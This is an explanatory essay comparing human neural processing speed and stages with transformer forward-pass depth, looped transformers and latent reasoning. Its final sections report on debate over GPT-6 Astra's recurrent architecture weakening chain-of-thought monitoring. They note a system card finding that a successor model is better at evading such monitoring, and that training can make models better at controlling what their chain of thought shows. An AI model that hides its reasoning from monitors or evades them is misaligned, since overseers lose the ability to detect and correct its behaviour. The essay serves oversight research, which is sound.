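People can think in many steps without words. Zheng and Meister describe memory champions who imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items they are memorising along the way. If someone silenced their inner speech by repeating a word aloud, their neurons would still feed activity back to one another. Inner speech is one of several ways a person can extend a calculation, while a standard transformer can do so only by writing tokens.

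Generating tokens is more like working on paper than like speaking silently, because written marks stay in place and other people can read them. Alan Turing based his theoretical machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, who writes down a symbol, reads it back and decides what to write next. But a person who stops writing can keep calculating, unlike a model that stops generating tokens.

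## One word in the brain and one token in the model

People read about one word every 250 milliseconds, which leaves time for 25 to 50 neural stages per word. A language model can produce a token in a small fraction of that time, and the exact fraction depends largely on how many chips the computation is split across.

### The time for one pass

Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022, has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters. Most of the arithmetic in a pass is multiplying a token's state by large tables of weights. If each layer has two of these multiplications, one after the other, a pass has 160 in series.

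Chips can often do the arithmetic much faster than they can read the weights from memory. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip at the time, can do 312 trillion operations a second and read about 2 trillion bytes a second. Suppose it multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by 16 tables of weights in turn. Reading the tables takes about 270 microseconds (millionths of a second), but the arithmetic takes less than 2. Companies therefore process many texts at once, so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them.

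To speed up a single pass, engineers can cut each table into blocks and give the blocks to different chips. Smaller blocks mean less arithmetic per chip, but below a certain size the chips spend most of their time moving numbers around. For machines with eight A100s each and a very fast network between them, the shortest time per multiplication that still keeps the chips fully busy is about 1.2 microseconds. Real chips are busy only 30 to 50% of the time, and data takes about 1.5 microseconds to start arriving, so 4 to 5 microseconds is more realistic. The whole pass then takes

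$$160 \times 4.5\ \mu\text{s} \approx 0.7\ \text{ms}$$

That is about 350 times faster than a person reads a word. Reaching that speed takes around 500 chips, which would have to process a couple of hundred texts at once to be worth their cost. The time may also be an underestimate, because a standard layer multiplies by fixed weights four times in series, and counting all four would double it to 1.4 milliseconds.

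With fewer chips, a pass takes longer. Chinchilla's weights fill 140 billion bytes, which eight A100s need 8.75 milliseconds to read. If each pass yields one token, they can't write more than 114 tokens a second of any one text. The table also includes a service that writes 50 tokens a second with a model of the same depth:

| Setting | Time per token | Time per layer | Tokens while a person reads one word | Layers during one neural stage |
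|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 chips, calculated | 0.7 ms | 9 µs | 357 | 570–1,140 |
| Eight chips, limited by memory | 8.75 ms | 109 µs | 29 | 46–91 |
| 50 tokens a second | 20 ms | 250 µs | 12.5 | 20–40 |

The model's speed advantage over the brain is larger per step than per word because the model runs 80 layers per token, which is more stages than the brain has time for per word. The time per pass can't always be worked out from how fast a service writes, because some services have a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model then checks all the guesses in one pass.

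### Neurons at 200 Hz and processors at 2 GHz

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted neurons, which he said fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), a rate ten million times higher.

At 200 Hz, spikes are 5 milliseconds apart, which is about as long as a short neural stage. A processor cycle lasts half a nanosecond. In the fastest setting in the table, one layer takes as long as 17,500 cycles. At 50 tokens a second, it takes as long as 500,000. Dividing Bostrom's ratio by these numbers gives the model's lead per layer:

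$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{17{,}500} \approx 570 \qquad\qquad \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} = 20$$

Most of the ten-million-fold lead disappears when we count whole layers, just as the million-fold lead of electronic switches did. We can't infer how long a useful thought takes from how long a single neuron or electronic switch takes to act, and hardly anything we would call a thought fits into 5 milliseconds.

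Clock speed matters for a fixed design, since a circuit that runs at a thousandth of the speed takes a thousand times as long to do anything. Power density supports a similar argument. A brain uses roughly 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, while a fast processor uses about 1,000, counting only the chip itself and assuming it is a millimetre thick. If someone could run the brain's own computations on silicon, they could probably run them faster by using far more power than a brain does. This is a reasonable argument about what hardware might eventually do, but it assumes that someone has worked out which computations to run, and we can't infer from it how fast a transformer thinks now.

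Comparing speeds also requires a task that both the model and the person can do. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 18,000 lines of code an hour, perhaps a hundred times as many as a programmer, but this is no advantage if the code doesn't work. Few people would say that a pocket calculator thinks faster than a person or a model because it multiplies faster.

On tasks that both a person and a model can do, the model's speed advantage depends on how many tokens it writes. At 50 tokens per second, a model that uses 60 tokens to multiply 47 by 36 takes 1.2 seconds, about eight times faster than a person who needs ten seconds. If it writes 10,000 tokens to solve a competition problem, it takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which may be no faster than a good student.

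### Deeper layers and later brain activity

A model and a brain might go through similar steps in the same order, even if a layer and a neural stage take very different amounts of time. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) looked for this similarity in nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words.

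The researchers gave the same words to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers. For each word, they took the model's state at every layer and reduced it from 1,600 numbers to 50. They fitted a linear formula to predict the activity at an electrode from these 50 numbers, and tested it on words they hadn't fitted it on. They repeated this for every layer at 161 moments, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after, to find when each layer best predicted brain activity.

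If the model and the brain work in the same order, deeper layers should best match brain activity at later moments. The table gives the rank correlation between a layer's position and the time of its best match, where 1 means every deeper layer peaks later. "Guessed" words are the 1,709 that GPT-2 XL ranked as most likely to come next, and "missed" words are the 1,808 that weren't among its top five predictions.

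| Region | Electrodes | Guessed words | Missed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The order is clear in three language regions and absent near the auditory cortex, where the brain is probably still processing sounds. Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers, gave similar results. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus, the effect disappears for the missed words, although Goldstein and colleagues describe it as holding for both kinds of word.

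Activity in the temporal pole best matches layer 1 about 100 milliseconds before a word begins, and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after it begins. Dividing those 500 milliseconds by the 47 steps between the layers gives 10.6 milliseconds per layer, very close to the usual estimate for a neural stage. The agreement is probably a coincidence. The researchers averaged the brain signal over 200 milliseconds at a time, which is far too coarse to separate events 10 milliseconds apart, and some neighbouring layers peaked together. The peaks were also closer together in other regions, so the time per layer would differ between regions.

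Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found the same order with a different method. They used magnetic recordings taken outside the heads of three people, who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time when it best matched the brain recordings was 0.99. That figure comes from only nine layers per model, and it measures how regular the order is, not how much of the brain's activity the models explain.

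Untrained models didn't show the order, so it isn't simply a result of stacking layers. In a family of eight models, the correlation increased with size, from a non-significant 0.44 for the smallest to 0.96 for the largest. It also increased with context, from 0.19 when Llama 3.2 3B received one word at a time to 0.93 when it had 1,000 words of context.

The order also appeared in two models with recurrent parts, Mamba and RecurrentGemma. Recurrence is relevant because Goldstein and colleagues saw the whole sequence within single brain regions. If the matches reflect real processing steps, a region may be reusing the same neurons for each step. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that stacked recurrent networks might therefore be a better model of the language areas.

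Both studies found the best match at an intermediate layer. It was layer 22 of 48 for the inferior frontal gyrus, and around 60% of the way up in Raugel and colleagues' models. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) attributes this to the middle layers building a rich description of the text, which the last layers narrow to a prediction of the next token. Someone listening to a podcast doesn't have to produce the next word, so the later part of a forward pass may have no close counterpart in a listener's brain.

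### Could the order come from the words?

Goldstein and colleagues represented each word with the model's state at the previous word. For "methods" in "You know my methods", they would use the states GPT-2 XL computes at "my". The lowest layers mostly represent "my", and the highest ones represent a prediction of what follows. The listener also hears "my" before "methods", so lower layers could match earlier brain activity just because they represent an earlier word.

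The timing roughly fits this explanation. The podcast has a word every 360 milliseconds on average. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports that brain activity best matches a word 150 to 200 milliseconds after it begins, which for the previous word would be 160 to 210 milliseconds before the current word begins. Layer 1's peak in the temporal pole is somewhat later, about 100 milliseconds before the current word begins.

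Goldstein and colleagues tested the simplest form of the explanation, that the order comes from steadily blending one word into the next. They replaced the 46 layers between the first and the last with plain mixtures of those two. The real layers showed a significantly stronger relation between depth and time than the mixtures did, so steady blending doesn't explain the order. The test doesn't rule out a more complicated shift from the previous word to the next.

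Raugel and colleagues' finding about context doesn't settle the matter either. The order might depend on context because both brains and models use it to work out what a word means, or because the layers have nothing to blend without earlier words.

Researchers can predict a person's brain activity from a word the person hasn't heard yet, and some have taken this as evidence that the brain anticipates the word. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with the sound of the speech in place of the brain recordings. The upcoming word predicted the earlier sound as well, even though a sound can't anticipate anything. Neighbouring words are related, so the next word carries information about the one before it.

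They got the same result with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues used. The result remained when they removed from each word's numbers everything that the previous word's numbers could predict, because the relationship between the words was still in the sound. Antonello (2026) also suggests, in the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, that the statistics of language may explain such results. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that matches before a word begins may be left over from earlier context.

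This is a good reason not to treat the early peaks as processing of a word that hasn't arrived. It is weaker evidence against the order of the layers, which Schönmann and colleagues didn't test, though their method could. If GPT-2 XL's layers also peaked in order when predicting the podcast's sound, the order in the brain data would be much less interesting.

### Do simpler features explain the match?

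A model's state contains a lot of simple information, such as a word's position in the text. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues checked how much this information matters in three widely used sets of brain recordings, extending an argument some of them had made in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024).

Some earlier studies of these recordings put sentences from the same passage into both the fitting data and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar activity regardless of their content. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no language and only treated nearby moments as similar. On this kind of test, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they instead put each passage entirely in the fitting data or entirely in the test data,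 the baseline's score fell to zero.

The choice of test also changed which layers seemed most brain-like. In the largest dataset, the early and late layers did best when the researchers mixed sentences from the same passage, but the middle layers did best when the researchers kept passages apart.

Even with the better test, simple features accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL could predict. These features were the position of the words, the rate at which they came and, for one dataset, a fixed list of numbers for each word. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved the predictions at only about 3% of locations in one dataset, 5% of electrodes in another and nowhere in the third.

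Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets, which don't include the podcast recordings. They also note that many other studies avoid the problems they found. Simple features could account for most of a model's overall match without explaining why deeper layers peak later, because a feature such as a word's position in the text is the same at every layer. But each layer might carry this information in a different form, so whether simple features explain the later peaks needs a direct test.

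As an alternative, Goldstein and colleagues described each word at four traditional levels of linguistics (its sounds, its meaningful parts, its grammar and its meaning). These descriptions matched the brain less well and showed no significant order in time, which makes it less likely that just any sensible list of linguistic features would match the brain well and show such an order. But this is a weak test of the traditional view, because four levels offer little chance of detecting an order and, as the researchers acknowledge, linguists could build the descriptions differently.

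### What a correlation leaves open

A linear formula that connects GPT-2 XL to a brain region can only show that the two share information. They may have computed it in different ways, just as a clock and a sundial show the same time by different mechanisms.

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) proposed a stricter standard. A model would have to beat several deliberately flawed versions of itself, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in the expected places when researchers removed part of its information, and predict a brain recording nearly as well as another brain recording does. None of the 146 comparisons Jia analysed met this standard, including those with the podcast recordings.

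To check that passing was possible, Jia also used one brain recording as the "model" of another. Repeated recordings from one dataset passed the test of similarity patterns, but the podcast recordings didn't. If one listener's brain fails as a model of another's, we can't conclude much from a language model's failure on the same data. Jia didn't test whether layers match the brain in order.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a less extreme result across three languages. A fixed list of numbers for each word predicted brain activity at least as well overall as mBERT, a multilingual transformer, though mBERT's context-dependent states still added some information. Context may therefore contribute to the match between model and brain without explaining most of it.

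The same problem arises when researchers count tokens instead of layers. De Varda and colleagues found that, on seven kinds of task, the number of tokens reasoning models write predicts how long people take. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object that this doesn't show that people and models reason alike, because harder problems could take both longer for different reasons. For example, a person, a mechanical calculator and a language model all take longer to multiply longer numbers, although they use different methods.

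### How much work is a word?

A word and a token are similar amounts of text, but one word can be several tokens. GPT-2 splits "Sherlock" into three. A person can read the name at a glance, but a model that generates one token at a time needs three forward passes to write it.

A model that only has to read the name needs one pass. Comparing 250 milliseconds with 0.7 or 20 therefore means comparing a person's reading with a model's writing. If we compared reading with reading, the model's time per word would be far shorter still, because it can take in a whole page in one pass.

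The 250 milliseconds are also only the interval between words, and the brain may spend longer than that on each one. Podcast listeners heard a new word every 360 milliseconds, but the matches in the temporal pole were spread over 500. If even part of this spread reflects work on the current word, the brain is still processing one word when the next arrives. A word could then go through more sequential neural stages than the 25 to 50 that fit into 250 milliseconds. Ordinary forward passes can't overlap like this while a model is writing.

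Words and tokens are reasonable units for comparing how fast a person and a model get through a text, but poor units for comparing serial work. Chinchilla runs every token through 80 layers, whether it is "the" or the answer to a sum, while people spend longer on some words than on others. The brain recordings don't provide a conversion rate between layers and brain processing either, since GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and Llama 2's 32 both correspond to the same listeners' brain activity.

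## GPT-6 Astra and transformers that reuse their layers

A model's layer count equals the number of layers a token passes through only if each layer runs once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, has 22 layers and runs every token through all of them twice before producing the next token. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1, so Raschka counts this as 44 layer applications. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B has 48 layers and runs them four times, which makes 192 applications. That is twice as many as in GPT-3, which has more than 60 times as many parameters.

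Some looped transformers repeat only part of the stack. If $a$ layers run once and $b$ layers run $r$ times, a token passes through

$$a + b \times r$$

layers in series. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with four layers that runs the middle two three times. The token goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the depth is $2 + 2 \times 3 = 8$.

### What a second round adds

Looping saves memory because the model stores one set of weights for several rounds, but running 22 layers twice still takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different layers once.

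The model also has to store separate attention keys and values for each round, since a token's state changes between the first round and the second. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the keys and values between rounds, which halved the memory needed to store them, but the model performed worse.

Keeping the rounds separate also keeps the depth fixed. A token in its first round can use only first-round results from earlier tokens, so every step along a path moves up by one application. No path is longer than 44 applications, however long the text is. If a token in its first round could use last-round results from earlier tokens, the path would get longer with every token.

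A second round could help with questions that require combining two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" If "Texas" first appears in layer 30 but the model stores state capitals only in layer 20, the model can retrieve "Austin" when the token goes through layer 20 again in the second round.

Looping doesn't give the model more facts to link, though. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment, *Beyond Parameters*, in which extra loops barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step maths problems.

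### How many rounds are useful?

The idea goes back at least to *Universal Transformers* (2018), which repeats a single layer and can vary the number of repetitions between tokens. After each round, a small trained function gives each token a halting probability, and the model stops working on a token once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a token would stop after the third round. Ouro has a similar mechanism for choosing which round supplies the output, but Raschka notes that the released code always computes all four rounds.

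In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested many more rounds. Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight stored layers. Two run at the start, four repeat, and two run at the end. In each round, the repeated layers receive the original input along with the previous round's result. They varied the number of rounds randomly during training so that the model would learn to work with different amounts of computation.

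| Rounds | Layers in series |
|---|---|
| 8 | 36 |
| 32 | 132 |
| 64 | 260 |

Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday situations, mostly levelled off after about eight rounds. Scores on GSM8K's maths problems and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, kept improving beyond that. We would expect this if maths and programming need more serial steps. But each round also adds to the total computation, so the improvement could come from the extra computation rather than from running the steps one after another.

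Developers of other looped models have chosen far fewer rounds. For Nanbeige, a third round brought only a small gain, slowed training and made it less stable. A fair comparison of looped and ordinary models has to give both the same amount of computation. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka discusses, did this by making the looped models narrower. It estimates that looping reduces the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by 7 to 18%.

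That saving is useful, but much smaller than the 50 to 90% that Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Kahn's figure is hard to reconcile with the computation needed to run every round, and may instead reflect savings in stored parameters.

### Looping within a token and latent reasoning

A looped model still ends by choosing a token, however many rounds it runs, and the next token's computation starts from that choice. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes an internal state from one token's computation to the next. Geiping and colleagues also call their loops "latent reasoning", so the two are easy to confuse.

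In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the top state D3 from the three-layer example could become E0, the input for the next position, without first being reduced to a word. The path then continues from the top of one column to the bottom of the next without passing through readable text.

A model can do this while writing text. The full-bandwidth transformer, introduced in August 2026, mixes the last token's top-layer state with the newly chosen word and uses the mixture as the next input. Raschka reports that a one-billion-parameter version wrote shorter chains of thought on a set of maths problems without losing accuracy, but they were no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. Redwood Research counts the whole path in such a model as opaque, because the written words are no longer the only route from one token to the next.

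A 60-layer model that loops twice would have a depth of $60 \times 2 = 120$ layers, while one that takes 1,000 latent steps would have a depth of $60 \times 1{,}000 = 60{,}000$ layers. Both examples assume that each layer has 84 gates and six long sums in series, as in GPT-3. The last column shows how long a brain would need to complete as many neural stages as the model has long sums.

| Design | Layers between readable tokens | Gates | Time at 5–10 ms per long sum |
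|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 60 | 5,040 | 1.8–3.6 seconds |
| Two rounds | 120 | 10,080 | 3.6–7.2 seconds |
| 1,000 latent steps | 60,000 | 5,040,000 | 30–60 minutes |

An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also goes through 60,000 layers, but people can read a token after every 60.

### The reports about Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written the next day, the article compared OpenAI's method to that of Geiping and colleagues and said OpenAI was limiting the method's use to keep the chain of thought legible.

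The news caused alarm because AI companies read models' chains of thought to catch unwanted behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, had argued that this is a valuable but imperfect way to oversee models. How well it works depends partly on the model's architecture. According to a talk on the paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a transformer can't carry out a sufficiently complicated computation in its internal states alone, so some of the reasoning has to appear as text. The deeper a single forward pass is, the more computation a model can do before it has to write out any reasoning. People on both sides of the Astra dispute had worked on the position paper together (TNW, 2026).

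Gizmodo reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had tested how well models solve maths problems without written reasoning, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI didn't.

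Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September that the reporting was confused. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

In his statement, Pachocki didn't say whether Astra loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement too. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers spoke of having limited the use of looping, which would confirm that Astra loops. But Pachocki's statement, which Raschka reproduces, doesn't mention such limits, and the analysis from the day after the report attributes the point about them to The Information. The claim that Astra is a looped transformer is therefore plausible but still rests on reporting.

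| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It reuses layers | Report by The Information, which Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without published figures |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | OpenAI's own safety overview |
| It runs three or four rounds | A guess in *How concerned should we be* |
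| It has a depth of 180 layers | An illustrative guess by Astral Codex Ten |

### What "within a factor of two" rules out

OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can calculate Astra's depth from Pachocki's statement. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as Astral Codex Ten supposes, Astra would have between 60 and 240 in series. At GPT-3's 84 gates per layer, 240 layers would be 20,160 gates, about 19% more than Redwood Research's maximum of 17,000 for open models. Pachocki's statement does rule out Astra taking hundreds of latent steps between written tokens.

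It also supports a reasonable defence of looping. If the concern is how much a model can work out before it writes something, then 60 layers run twice should be no more worrying than 120 ordinary layers. The looped model may be slightly less powerful, because it must use the same weights both times.

Greenblatt replied that the number of rounds might be low now but easy to increase. An ordinary model's depth is fixed before training, whereas a company could train a looped model cheaply with a few rounds and run it with more later. Geiping and colleagues' model gives this some support, because it could make good use of 64 rounds although it had rarely run that many in training. Nanbeige's small gain from a third round counts against it. It is unknown how far the number of rounds could usefully be raised in a model as large as Astra.

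Even a doubling of depth could matter. *How concerned should we be* mentions an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double a model's time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, twice the depth would multiply the time horizon by

$$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

This matches the ratio between the rough estimates of 18.7 minutes for Astra and 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The match is weak evidence because both estimates are very uncertain, Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5, and better training could have produced the same improvement. The 1.3 figure comes from experiments with several confounding factors, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

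There is no agreed depth at which a model's hidden reasoning becomes dangerous. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it can't perform more than 100,000 serial operations in a row without going through readable words. He put GPT-3's forward pass at about 400 operations, which would allow 250 passes in a row. By Redwood Research's count of 8,064 gates, the same limit would allow only 12. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubts that such generous limits help at all, because experts on circuit complexity told him that a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much.

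### Why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Outsiders can see that Astra can do more reasoning without writing it down, even if they don't know its architecture. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the model seems to solve hard competition maths problems entirely in its head. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

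It is less clear whether greater depth caused the decline. Redwood Research considers the cause unknown but says the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant factor. Raschka is more sceptical and attributes the decline mostly to shorter chains of thought, which more capable models tend to write anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar results, but few people would conclude from this that Sol is much harder to understand.

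Pachocki said in September that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. But in a study published on 10 November, he and colleagues at OpenAI found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Architecture therefore seems to be one cause among several, but they don't say in the study's summary how much it contributed in Astra's case.

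OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its system card, the safety report published with the model, says that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as the blogger Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those tests measure behaviour, so they don't show whether either model loops. Redwood Research has called on AI companies to report their models' opaque serial depth and have outsiders verify it, and even a single figure for Astra would settle much of the argument.

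### Does looping make a model more like a brain?

A looped transformer resembles the brain in one important way, in that the same units perform several steps. We can't work out the number of serial steps from Ouro's 48 stored layers, or from the half-dozen areas of the ventral stream, without knowing how many times a signal goes through them.

Some looped models, such as the Universal Transformer, can spend more rounds on some tokens than on others, much as the monkeys' brains took longer to recognise difficult pictures. Nanbeige always runs two rounds, so it can't do this.

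When Nanbeige generates a token, layer 1 can't start the second round until layer 22 has finished the first. Neurons in V1, by contrast, keep responding to the picture while IT and other later areas process V1's first results. The neurons' voltages also change continuously, so there is no point at which one round ends and the next begins.

Feedback in the brain also takes many more routes than in Nanbeige, where it goes only from the top layer to the bottom one. An area of the cortex can influence the one below it long before a signal has gone through the whole hierarchy, so different loops can run at the same time, some of them within a single area. Geiping and colleagues' model is a little closer to the brain because it receives the original input again in every round, much as the eyes keep sending signals while a person looks at a picture. But it still completes all four repeated layers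 before anything goes back.

The largest difference is that a looped transformer, like an ordinary one, passes only the chosen token back to its first layer. Information computed in the final round but not reflected in that token therefore can't affect the first round for the next token. Ordinary RNNs and latent-reasoning models do carry their internal states forward, so they resemble the brain more closely in this respect.
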